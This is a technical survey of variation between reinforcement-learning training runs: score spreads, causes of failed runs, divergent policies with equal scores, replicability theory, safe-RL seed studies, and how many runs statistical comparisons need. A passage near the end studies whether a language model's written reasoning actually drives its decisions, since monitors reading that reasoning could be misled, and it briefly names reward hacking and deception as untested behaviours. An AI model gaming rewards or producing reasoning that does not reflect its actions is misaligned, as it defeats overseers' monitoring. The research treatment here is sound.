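A run's score in this study is normally its average return over the whole of training, so it also reflects how quickly the agent learned. For example, a run whose return jumps from 0 to 850 after 10% of training scores 765, while one that makes the same jump after 60% scores 340, although both finish at 850. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore also report some results for the end of training alone.

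One study ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, with 10 million steps per run for PPO and 1 million for SAC. SAC's results generally varied less, but both algorithms varied widely on some tasks. A statistical test found significant evidence against a bell-shaped distribution for about 68% of the sets of results, many of which were lopsided or had two clusters.

On pendulum-swingup, in which the agent must swing a hanging pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. As in the invented example, a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failed runs. The average learning curve was also misleading, because no individual run followed it. Tanaka and Mahmood instead plot every run and highlight the actual curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

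For comparison, they trained two image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each by supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The largest IPR-90 among these three models was 5%, which they adopted as a rough standard for acceptable variation.

They then used the measure in three case studies. In one, they added two kinds of normalisation to PPO and SAC: layer normalisation, and penultimate normalisation, which scales the features in the second-to-last layer to a fixed length. They compared the versions using two ratios:

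ρ = IPR-90 with the change / IPR-90 without it

κ = median score without the change / median score with it

A useful change has both ratios below 1. The second ratio is necessary because a change that made every run fail would also reduce the spread. For PPO, normalisation generally narrowed the spread or raised the scores, especially when both kinds were combined. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. All the experiments used the default settings, so SAC might benefit from normalisation with different settings.

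The other two case studies compared algorithms. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN. All the figures below are percentages of the score range, averaged over tasks. They were measured at the end of training, except those in the last column.

| Algorithm | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | IPR-90 | IPR-90, whole run |
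|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, control | 21 | 30 | 39 | 33 | 29 |
| SAC, control | 26 | 32 | 41 | 25 | 20 |
| TD-MPC, control | 42 | 49 | 53 | 11 | 12 |
| TD-MPC2, control | 39 | 50 | 54 | 17 | 18 |
| DQN, Atari | 8 | 21 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| Rainbow, Atari | 61 | 72 | 82 | 21 | 14 |

TD-MPC had the narrowest spread of the control algorithms, although it trained for only 500,000 steps. Its average spread was about twice the 5% standard. The percentiles for control cover 48 tasks, but the IPR-90 covers only the 21 on which every algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored at least 200 out of 1,000. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because runs that all fail have similar scores and would look repeatable. On 17 of the 48 tasks, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200, so its narrow spread applies to tasks it can learn.

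The Atari comparison covers five games, with 100 runs of each algorithm per game. DQN and Rainbow had similar spreads, but Rainbow's 5th percentile was on average far above DQN's 95th, so their risks of a low score were very different. A developer who needs a minimum score therefore needs to know the low percentiles as well as the spread.

For PPO, SAC, DQN and Rainbow, the spread between runs was wider at the end of training than over the whole run. This suggests that the runs differed in more than how soon they learned the task, since otherwise the slower ones should have been catching up by then.

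### The best median is not always the most reliable

Chan and colleagues compared five control algorithms, running each 30 times per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median scores, which were about equal, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. Both did relatively badly on the reliability measures taken after training, with the policy fixed.

They also analysed published training data for four relatives of DQN on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, an algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of returns. But IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though not always significantly.

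These comparisons use average rankings, so they show which algorithm did better but not by how much. The Atari data has only five runs per game. The order can also change between tasks. SAC's dispersion across runs was as good as or better than the other algorithms' on most control tasks, but slightly worse on HalfCheetah.

Tanaka and Mahmood's figures contain another example. At the end of training, TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher median than TD-MPC but a lower 5th percentile and a wider spread. A team that could train only one policy, and couldn't afford a bad one, might reasonably choose the older algorithm. (Runs with the same score can still behave differently, which none of these measures would detect.)

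### Why some runs fail

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) investigated the causes in the most detail, in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*. They studied DrQ-v2, an actor-critic algorithm that learns to control simulated bodies from images, on five tasks known for high variation. On some tasks, much of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. In the walking task, the other runs all reached similar scores.

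Bjorck and colleagues found little evidence that an unlucky start causes some runs to fail. They trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and their first, randomly collected experience, but no other randomness. If some starts were bad, both agents in a pair would tend to fail together. The correlation between their scores was close to zero, although ten pairs per task are too few to rule out a modest effect.

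This seems to contradict the Breakout experiment, where changing the initial weights produced the largest relative spread. The algorithms and tasks differ, but both results can also be true of one system. When small differences cascade, changing the initial weights changes the outcome, but nobody can tell from the weights whether it will be good. The same weights may succeed in one run and fail in the next because a single batch of data was different, so searching for good initial weights would be pointless.

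Bjorck and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations:

- The tasks might have required such precise actions that only lucky agents found them. But when the researchers replaced a growing share of a good policy's actions with random ones, its return fell gradually.
- The agents might have failed because they couldn't yet extract useful features from the images. But starting with a trained image encoder left the average standard deviation at 174, compared with 181 without it.

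The failing walkers all took extreme actions. The actor's last step uses the function tanh(x) to squeeze each output x into the range from −1 to 1, because the simulated joints have limited strength. Its slope is 0.42 at x = 1 but only 0.00018 at x = 5. The learning signal is multiplied by that slope, so an actor with an output of 5 learns about 2,300 times more slowly than one with an output of 1, and it keeps pushing its joints at almost full strength. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and most of them got out of it.

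### Which changes narrow the spread

If large outputs cause the failures, limiting them should help. Bjorck and colleagues tested several changes, including some general methods for stabilising training, with ten seeds on each of the five tasks. The scores are out of 1,000.

| Change | Average score | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 |
| Penultimate normalisation in the actor | 478 | 84 |
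| Penultimate normalisation in the actor and critic | 568 | 92 |
| Penalty on large outputs | 468 | 100 |
| Layer normalisation | 507 | 142 |
| Raising the learning rate gradually from zero | 384 | 169 |
| Clipping gradients to length 1 | 351 | 188 |
| Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input | 279 | 105 |

Penultimate normalisation works because features of fixed length can't make the outputs grow without limit. In the walking task, using it in both networks cut the standard deviation between runs from 350 to 7. Gradient clipping did not reduce the average spread, as expected if the problem is gradients that are too small. Spectral normalisation did reduce it, but partly because it made the agents perform worse.

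Combining penultimate normalisation with the penalty and some early training on image features raised the average score to 594 and lowered the average standard deviation to 82, this time over 40 seeds. Bjorck and colleagues then tested the combination on 16 more tasks. Across all 21 tasks, it cut the average standard deviation by more than half, but scores fell on two of them, cheetah run and quadruped walk.

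Four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation had sparse rewards, like the walking robot that gets no reward until it reaches the mark. For these, Bjorck and colleagues changed how the algorithm uses its two critics. The algorithm had used the lower of their two estimates, which guards against overestimation but can make the estimates too low. They instead trained the critics towards the average and continued the extra training on image features, which brought the total reduction in variation to more than a factor of three.

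All of these results concern one algorithm on one set of simulated tasks, and Bjorck and colleagues expect the best remedy to depend on the algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood's results support this, since penultimate normalisation helped PPO but not SAC. One possible reason is that SAC already rewards its policy for varying its actions, which discourages extreme outputs. Layer normalisation prevented the critic from diverging in Bu and colleagues' SAC experiments, but they chose a setup in which divergence was common. It may do little for SAC at its default settings, where divergence is presumably rarer.

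## When runs with equal scores behave differently

Two training runs can end with the same score but different policies. Suppose the walking robot's room has an open stairwell beside the direct path to the mark. After one run, the robot passes a metre from the stairwell. After another, it passes five centimetres from the edge. Both robots reach the mark in every test episode, so both score 100, and the spread between their scores is zero. But if a sensor error shifts each robot's path ten centimetres towards the stairwell, only the robot near the edge falls.

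### Three levels of sameness

Two policies have equal scores if their average returns over the test episodes are the same. They behave the same in the tested states if their action probabilities match in every state the test covers. They are the same policy if their action probabilities match in every possible state.

Identical policies always behave the same in tests, and policies that behave the same in every state they reach have equal scores. But policies with equal scores can behave differently, as the two robots by the stairwell do. Policies can also differ even though they behave the same in tests. For example, two robots that both keep a metre away might react differently when the lights go out, if no test included darkness.

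Some differences between runs don't matter. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) shows two different policies that the same algorithm learned for a small grid with two goals. One policy was more likely to reach the left goal and the other the right. Both may be nearly optimal, but Eaton and colleagues point out that in practice it is often hard to tell whether they are.

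Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how differently an algorithm's policies behave:

V = average of D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s))

The average is over pairs of training runs i and j and over states s. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and in the experiments it is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The states come from episodes of the trained policies, so V doesn't measure disagreement in states that none of them reaches, such as the dark room.

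Hussing and colleagues trained two variants of SAC on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. Both variants achieved high returns, but the divergence between runs was very large. When a simulated cheetah had to run from the same starting position, one trained policy began with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. A developer who changes the reward, retrains and sees a new gait therefore can't tell whether the new reward or the seed caused it. Hussing and colleagues argue that this divergence makes debugging and safety validation unreliable.

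### Training runs to agree

SAC gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated value and α is a temperature. Suppose one run learns a value of 99 for the route far from the stairwell and 98 for the near route, and another run learns the reverse. With α = 0.1, the robot trained in each run takes its higher-valued route more than 99.99% of the time, so the two robots almost always take different routes. With α = 10, each takes its higher-valued route only 52.5% of the time, so their policies are nearly the same.

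Hussing and colleagues prove a general version of this for a finite set of actions. Let d be the largest difference between two runs' action values in a state. If both runs use a temperature of at least d/κ in that state, the KL divergence between their policies there is at most 2κ.

However, runs can agree and still perform badly. At α = 10, both robots choose almost at random, and each walks beside the stairwell about half the time. QED, the method Hussing and colleagues built on their theorem, therefore raises the temperature only where the action values are uncertain and lowers it as they settle. A single run has no access to another run's values, so QED uses the disagreement between the run's own two critics as a proxy for disagreement between runs.

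QED reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100, with little loss of return when its strength was well chosen. At the strictest setting, the variant of SAC designed to cope with unfamiliar actions lost about 5% of its performance, and the other variant lost more than 10%. The policies' actions also became more similar, which suggests that the lower divergence did not come from broad action distributions alone. On tasks with many joints, the trade-off was worse, and the divergence often stayed above 1, which Hussing and colleagues consider too high for policies to behave similarly over many steps.

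More consistent behaviour also narrowed the spread of returns by up to half for the first variant. The spread didn't narrow for the second, because some of its runs became unstable and failed to learn.

### Identical policies from fresh data

Computer scientists have also studied when an algorithm can output exactly the same policy twice. Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed the standard definition in 2022. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

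Pr[ A(S₁; r) ≠ A(S₂; r) ] ≤ ρ

for every possible source of data. Here S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same source, and r is the algorithm's internal randomness, which both executions share. In reinforcement learning, the source is an environment and the output is a policy. With ρ = 0.05, two executions must give identical policies at least 95% of the time. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Karbasi and colleagues, notes that a shared random seed can supply r.

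Two runs that share the randomness r can agree exactly by using it to pick the same random rounding boundaries. With fixed boundaries, nearly equal estimates can round to different values, as when rounding to the nearest tenth turns 0.549 into 0.5 and 0.551 into 0.6. More data doesn't solve this if the true value is exactly 0.55, because the estimates will keep landing on both sides of it.

A replicable algorithm instead shifts the rounding grid by a random amount taken from r, so both runs use the same grid. The chance that a boundary falls between the two estimates is then 0.002/0.1, or 2%, whatever the true value is. In the other 98% of cases, both runs output the same number, which is at most 0.05 from their estimates. If each run drew its own shift, the grids wouldn't line up and the rounded values would almost never match.

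This agreement requires a lot of data. The gap between two estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the chance of a mismatch takes four times the data. All the estimates also have to match at once. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 estimates, so each may have only 1/400 of the allowed chance of a mismatch and needs 160,000 times as many samples as it would if it were the only one.

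Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduced the number of samples needed by choosing the actions for all states jointly. The table shows how the total number of samples grows with the number of states S and actions A. It omits constants, logarithms and the factors for accuracy, ρ and episode length, so the last column is only for comparing the rows.

| Result | Must the agent explore? | Growth in samples | For S = 100, A = 4 |
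|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Yes | SA | 400 |
| *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* | No | S²A² | 160,000 |
| Eaton and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | S⁷A⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hopkins and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | S²A | 40,000 |

An agent that doesn't have to explore can request a sample from any state, as in some simulators. Hopkins and colleagues also prove that a replicable agent that must explore needs at least on the order of S² samples, so some extra samples are unavoidable when states far outnumber actions. Their algorithm that uses the fewest samples has no known computationally efficient implementation, and their computationally efficient version needs about S³A samples.

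Extensions to larger problems are further from practical use. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) replaces the table of values with weighted sums of d features. For an agent that must explore, the bound on the data needed grows as d⁵⁶, so doubling the number of features multiplies it by about 7 × 10¹⁶. In a pole-balancing experiment with 100 runs, a simpler method based on the same rounding needed only a fraction of an existing dataset to produce identical weights.

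They also tried rounding the action values of neural networks on two Atari games, with 15 runs per version. Rounding made the policies choose the same action more often, but on Breakout the return was low because they chose the same wrong actions. Adding regularisation restored the return and kept the policies' choices consistent. Replicability is therefore not evidence of safety, since an algorithm can train every robot to travel along the edge of the stairwell.

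*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) extends the definition to choices that have costs as well as rewards. (In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and there are no states.) Two executions must use the same strategy in every round, so the guarantee covers behaviour during learning as well as at the end.

### Why replicability does not describe seed-to-seed variation

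Formal replicability keeps the internal randomness fixed and changes the data. Developers who compare seeds change the internal randomness, and usually the data as well. A third kind of test keeps both fixed to see whether a run repeats exactly:

| Test | Algorithm's randomness | Environment's randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Same | Same |
| Formal replicability | Same | New |
| Comparison of seeds | New | Usually new |

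In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training in the Gazebo robot simulator, five PPO runs with the same seed learned to hover with identical learning curves. Five runs with different seeds produced widely scattered curves, even though the environment's seed stayed the same.

An algorithm can be almost perfectly replicable with the same seed and still produce different policies with different seeds. Suppose the robot's true values are 0.50 for the far route and 0.51 for the near one, and the algorithm rounds each value on a separate, randomly shifted grid with steps of 0.1. Either route may have the higher rounded value, depending on the shifts, so nearly every run may avoid the stairwell with one seed but pass close to it with another. If a company publishes its seed, an auditor can reproduce its policy from fresh data but learns nothing about the policies that other seeds would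 produce.

### Reproducibility within one policy

A single policy can also behave differently from one episode to the next. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes two hypothetical robots with the same expected return. One cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while the other cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. Most people would probably prefer the second robot.

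Flageat and colleagues therefore propose judging a policy by a lower confidence bound:

LCB = P − ασ

P is the expected return, and σ is the spread of returns over repeated episodes, measured as the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the returns from their median. The user chooses α according to how much consistency matters.

They tested the idea on two simulated robots with several kinds of noise, using 256 episodes per policy and ten seeds. On Ant with noisy actions, SAC had an expected return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119. Policies trained with evolution strategies had a lower expected return of 4,349 but a MAD of only 0.87. By these figures, evolution strategies are preferable once α exceeds about 20. When only the starting position and the physics were random, the spreads were so small that the order changes only at an α of about 1,400. On HalfCheetah, evolution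 strategies gave a wider spread than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise, so their advantage depends on the robot.

The MAD is a poor choice for safety because it can be unaffected by failures, as in the breakfast example. Suppose a superb breakfast is worth 100, burnt eggs are worth 0, and the second robot always earns 85. The first robot's median is 100, and 85% of its returns equal the median, so its MAD is 0. Both robots then have an LCB of 85 for every α. If σ is the standard deviation instead and α = 1, the first robot's LCB falls to about 49.

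Flageat and colleagues also measure how reproducible behaviour is, for instance by comparing how long each foot touches the ground in different episodes. People can learn to stay out of a kitchen robot's way if it always takes the same path to fetch ingredients. A robot that changes its path at random may score just as well, but someone could get hurt.

### Safety behaviour in repeated runs

Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost signal as well as a reward. The robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it takes within half a metre of the stairwell, and have to keep its expected total cost within a limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe-learning algorithms on eight simulated tasks, usually with ten seeds per algorithm. They considered a policy safe if its cost averaged less than 25 per episode over 128 test episodes.

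Their summary lists the share of tasks on which each algorithm was safe, but a result for a whole algorithm can hide an unsafe run. If nine policies have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 150, the average is 24, which is below the limit, even though the tenth policy's cost is six times the limit. A developer about to deploy one of the ten needs to know that policy's cost, and a buyer of the algorithm needs to know how many of the ten exceeded the limit.

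People who check a language model's written reasoning for bad intentions may be misled if that reasoning doesn't influence what the model does. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied this influence in Qwen3-8B, which had to decide when to speak up in a group conversation and when to stay silent. They trained it with GRPO, using three seeds for each of two rewards. One reward was for correct decisions only, and the other added a bonus if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision.

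To measure how much the content of the reasoning mattered, Mendi and Bent compared two changes. Before this training, cutting the reasoning off halfway altered 27.7% of the model's decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler text of the same length altered 40.3%. The gap of 0.126 means that keeping half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did. After training, the gaps were:

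| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the simpler reward, the sign of the effect depended on the seed. Each of the three results was statistically significant by itself, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently reached either conclusion. Each significance test used many decisions by one model, so it measured that model precisely but provided only one observation of the training method. The average gap was 0.056 higher with the bonus, but with three runs with the bonus and three without, the standard error of that difference is about 0.055. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, not the test question, as the unit of comparison.

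This evidence is thin because it comes from six runs on one task. It also concerns only how much a model relies on its reasoning. Neither Mendi and Bent nor Tomilin and colleagues measured reward hacking or deception, so their results don't show how much these behaviours vary between runs. Researchers could find out by training the same model ten times, giving every copy the same tests, and publishing how often each one misbehaves.

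Training selects policies for their return, and policies with equal returns can differ in any way that the reward leaves out. A safety test of one policy is therefore direct evidence about that policy only. This is a reason to measure safety behaviour in every run, even if it turns out to vary little between runs.

### Would a better reward make the differences harmless?

The fault lies partly with the reward. If it included everything that people care about, two policies with equal expected returns would be equally good, and it would not matter which one training produced. For example, a suitable penalty for walking near the stairwell would give the two robots different scores, and training would favour the safer route.

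Even with a perfect reward, developers can only estimate the expected return. Suppose they raise the penalty for a fall from 100 to 10,000. One policy never falls but runs out of time in 5% of episodes, for an expected return of 95. Another falls in about one episode in 2,000 and otherwise reaches the mark in time, which also gives 95. In a test of 500 episodes, the second policy has a 78% chance of never falling and scoring 100. The developers would then probably choose this policy, even though it sometimes falls, unless they also tested how each one behaves near the stairwell.

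Designers usually find the right reward by trial and error. For example, they might add a penalty for going near an edge, retrain the robot, and check whether it now keeps away. If the robot's route depends on the random seed, one new run can't show whether the penalty worked, so they need to compare behaviour over several runs.

Rewarding a safety property directly can also fail. The bonus in *Why2Speak* was meant to make the model rely more on its reasoning, but the average gap fell from 0.126 before training with the bonus to 0.084 afterward. Mendi and Bent suggest that the bonus partly rewarded the model for needing some text where its reasoning goes, whatever that text contained.

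Finally, a reward can't directly correct behaviour in situations that never occur in training. If the lights never go out, even a perfect penalty for approaching the stairwell won't show the robot what to do in the dark. Two runs with the same score may leave it behaving differently in the dark.

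## How many runs and tests are enough

The number of training runs a developer needs depends on the claim the runs have to support. Ten runs may give a usable estimate of an algorithm's average score, but they can't show that it beats a slightly weaker algorithm, and they will usually include no example of a failure that affects one run in fifty.

### Estimating an average

The ten scores of the walking robot (−8, 62, 70, 70, 78, 80, 84, 84, 88 and 92) have a mean of 70. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. The bootstrap, which has nothing to do with the bootstrapping in the deadly triad, builds one by resampling:

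1. Draw ten scores at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute their mean.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means.

For this list the bootstrap interval runs from about 51 to 83, while the t interval, which assumes bell-shaped scores, runs from 49 to 91. The bootstrap interval is lopsided because the −8 appears several times in some resamples and is missing from 35% of them. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default, although it generally needs more runs to give a tight interval. They would use the t interval only after checking that the distribution suits it.

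The bootstrap only resamples observed scores. If one run in ten fails, 73% of three-run experiments contain no failure, and an interval computed from those runs can't extend below the lowest successful score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested bootstrap intervals on Atari games. They resampled runs separately within each game before combining the games, which gives the bootstrap more scores to draw on. The resulting intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

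The same paper popularized the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games. Researchers usually summarized such results by the median of the 26 game averages, which depends on only one or two games, so it is noisy. Even with 100 runs, the medians from two batches of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, compared with a total improvement of 0.08 over a rival algorithm. The plain mean can be dominated by a few games with enormous scores.

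To compute the interquartile mean over several tasks, researchers pool the scores from all the runs and average the middle half. They can detect a given improvement with far fewer runs this way than with the median. But the interquartile mean can hide failures, as in the earlier example with 20 failed runs out of 100. It can even hide failure on whole tasks. If an algorithm always fails on two tasks out of eight, all of those failures can fall in the lowest quarter of the pooled scores, which the average leaves out.

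A developer who cares about low scores can add the optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend. It is the average shortfall below a target, counting runs at or above the target as zero. With a target of 80, the gap for the robot's ten scores is 12.8, and the one failed run accounts for 8.8 of that.

### The CRAX seed study

The safe-learning benchmark CRAX runs fast enough that its developers, Tomilin and colleagues, could measure how many seeds its comparisons need. They trained seven safe-learning algorithms and ordinary PPO with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, then computed the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks and algorithms, the half-width was about 90% of the mean with 2 seeds, 40% with 3 and 22% with 5, and it shrank slowly with more seeds.

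If the spread between runs were known, the interval would shrink with the square root of the number of seeds, from 90% at two seeds to 57% at five. The actual interval shrinks faster, presumably because small-sample intervals are widened to account for the unknown spread.

The averages combine tasks with very different half-widths. With ten seeds, the half-width was only about 5% on two navigation tasks but still about 30% on the hardest three. On two tasks it was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later ones did not, which a developer could not have known from the three-seed interval.

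Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results. That is a reasonable compromise for ranking algorithms, but their percentage interval widths don't transfer directly to a safety limit, because they average reward and cost together and because any interval looks wide as a percentage of an average cost near zero. A developer checking a limit should work in units of cost. If the average cost is 20, the limit is 25 and the standard deviation between runs is 10, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval has to be below 5. Solving 1.96 × 10/√n = 5 gives n ≈ 15.4, so the developer needs 16 runs.

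### Runs and episodes

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. Training runs differ from one another, and the developer tests each one in a limited number of episodes. For k runs with m test episodes each, the variance of the average is

R/k + E/(km)

where R is the variance between the runs' true scores and E is the variance between episodes of one policy. Suppose R = 100 and E = 900. Five runs of 100 episodes give a standard error of 4.7, and 50 runs of 10 episodes give 1.9, although both use 500 episodes. With five runs, even unlimited testing would only bring the standard error down to 4.5.

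Fifty runs may still be a poor use of money, because training usually costs much more than testing. If one training run costs as much as c test episodes, the best number of test episodes per run for a fixed budget is √(cE/R), which is 300 when c = 10,000.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares the costs of more runs and more tests in an experiment that did not involve reinforcement-learning training. Language models revised the software around an agent in 27 independent sequences of revisions. The experiment could reliably detect an average change of about 6.4 points. Under the paper's assumptions about noise, unlimited repeat tests would have lowered this threshold only to about 5.9 points. Testing every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more. For about $85,000, the researchers could have run 126 sequences, enough to detect a change of about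 3 points.

The test environments are a sample too. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents in a family of grid worlds, separates the variance into four parts: differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the tendency of some seeds to do better on particular maps, and noise when the same agent repeats the same map. If every algorithm plays the same maps, the differences in difficulty cancel in a comparison between algorithms, but they still add uncertainty to estimates of performance on new maps. If maps differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 10 and the developer tests on ten of them, the estimated average for new maps has a standard error of at least 3.2, however many agents the developer trains.

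### Comparing two algorithms

Suppose two algorithms have the same standard deviation s between runs, and a researcher trains each of them n times. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the researcher announces a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n) and solving gives the number of runs per algorithm:

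n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

| True gain | s = 0.025 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.03 | 11 | 44 | 175 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 99 | 393 |

The middle column matches the figures that Verma (2026) calculates in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* for his own language-model experiments, where s was about 0.05. On that basis he doubts most reported gains of two percentage points, including many of his own. He also warns that s must be the spread between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions.

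Reducing s can take less compute than adding runs. In one comparison, Verma found that training with 4-bit weights gave about a third of the usual spread between runs, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7.

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of s. As noted for the Breakout experiments, five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. If 16 runs are planned from five pilot runs, the number actually needed could therefore be anywhere from 6 to about 130. For the walking robot, with s = 29, ten runs per algorithm would reliably detect only a gap of 36 points or more.

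**Permutation tests** do not assume that scores follow a bell curve. If two algorithms are equivalent, the labels on their scores are arbitrary, so the researcher computes the difference in means for every way of relabelling the scores. The real difference counts as significant if at most 5% of the labellings give a difference at least as large in either direction. With three runs per algorithm, there are 20 ways to label the six scores. Even if every score of one algorithm beats every score of the other, two of the 20 labellings (the real one and the one with the algorithms swapped) give a difference that large. The result is then 10%, so three runs per algorithm are never enough to show a significant difference. With five runs each, there are 252 labellings, and complete separation gives 0.8%.

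Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of 18 papers on simulated robots at a major 2022 conference used only three to five runs. Their method, AdaStop, lets researchers add runs in batches until the result is clear. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch would produce too many false alarms. With six tests, the chance of at least one rises from 5% to roughly 15%. AdaStop avoids this by dividing the 5% among the planned tests. For two algorithms and six batches of five runs, the threshold for each test is 0.83%, which is just high enough to stop after the first batch if every run of one algorithm scores higher than every run of the other.

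Mathieu and colleagues needed five runs of each algorithm on Half-Cheetah to judge SAC most likely better than PPO. On Hopper, they found no difference after 30 runs of each and reported that the algorithms perform equally. That wording is too strong, because the test may have had too few runs to detect a difference. To support a claim of equality, researchers must choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared seven ways of training an agent, with three seeds each and a margin of 3 percentage points. All six planned comparisons were inconclusive, including one where the averages differed by 7 points.

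Small samples cause another problem for these equivalence tests. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) drew groups of runs from 1,000 runs of one configuration. With five runs per group, the test declared the groups equivalent 38% of the time, while the planning formula predicted 12%. This verdict was correct, since all the runs came from the same configuration, but it was more frequent than predicted because small groups rarely include a badly trained run. For the same reason, small groups are poorly suited to detecting such runs.

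Comparing more algorithms makes a false alarm more likely. Five algorithms make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% significance level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time if the algorithms were equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by ten, which raises the number of runs needed from the 16 in the table to 27. AdaStop uses a less conservative step-down procedure. It compares the largest observed difference between algorithms with the largest differences that arise when the algorithm labels on the runs are shuffled. If the observed difference is significant, AdaStop sets that pair aside and repeats the test on the remaining pairs.

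AdaStop's guarantee is exact for testing whether two distributions of scores are identical, but only approximate for comparing their means. Mathieu and colleagues therefore advise setting the maximum number of runs per algorithm to at least 30, even if the test often stops sooner. The method also handles only one task at a time.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer reporting a confidence interval for the difference to running a significance test. Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gain, so a trivial gain can pass the test and a large one can fail. An interval shows both the size of the gain and its uncertainty, which makes it better to publish, though a team planning an experiment still needs the power calculation. When they re-examined published improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 games, they found that several had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older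 method on a randomly chosen game.

### How tuning biases a comparison

Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the step size. DQN has 16 of them and Rainbow has 25. If researchers tune their own method carefully but run the competing method with default settings, the difference in results reflects the tuning as well as the methods.

When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 in CRAX, three algorithms overtook the previous leader on a block-pushing task, as their rewards rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Three of the safe-learning methods kept cost close to its limit under most settings, so their safety depended less on tuning than their reward did.

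Tuning also inflates the score of the chosen setting. Suppose a researcher tries 25 equally good settings with three runs each, and s is 0.05. The best of the 25 averages is expected to be 0.057 above the true value, which is more than the gain of 0.05 that takes 16 runs to detect. The researcher can remove this bias by retraining with the chosen setting on fresh seeds and reporting only those runs.

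Choosing among checkpoints has the same effect. The published results for CURL, an Atari method, were based on the highest scores reached during training instead of the final ones. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER, an older method, the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm relies on tuning. They rescale the scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile of all observed results is 0 and the 95th is 1. An algorithm's sensitivity is then

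(average score with the best setting for each environment) − (average score with the best single setting for all of them)

Suppose one setting scores 0.9 at walking and 0.3 at swimming, another scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a third scores 0.7 at both. Tuning separately for each task gives an average score of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best single setting is the third, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.7 = 0.15.

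They applied this to PPO and six versions of it with added normalisation, in over 4.3 million runs on five simulated robots. No version both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of normalising the advantages (how much better an action was than expected) raised the tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose more than the score. A team that adopts one of these without tuning it for its own robot may therefore see little of the published gain.

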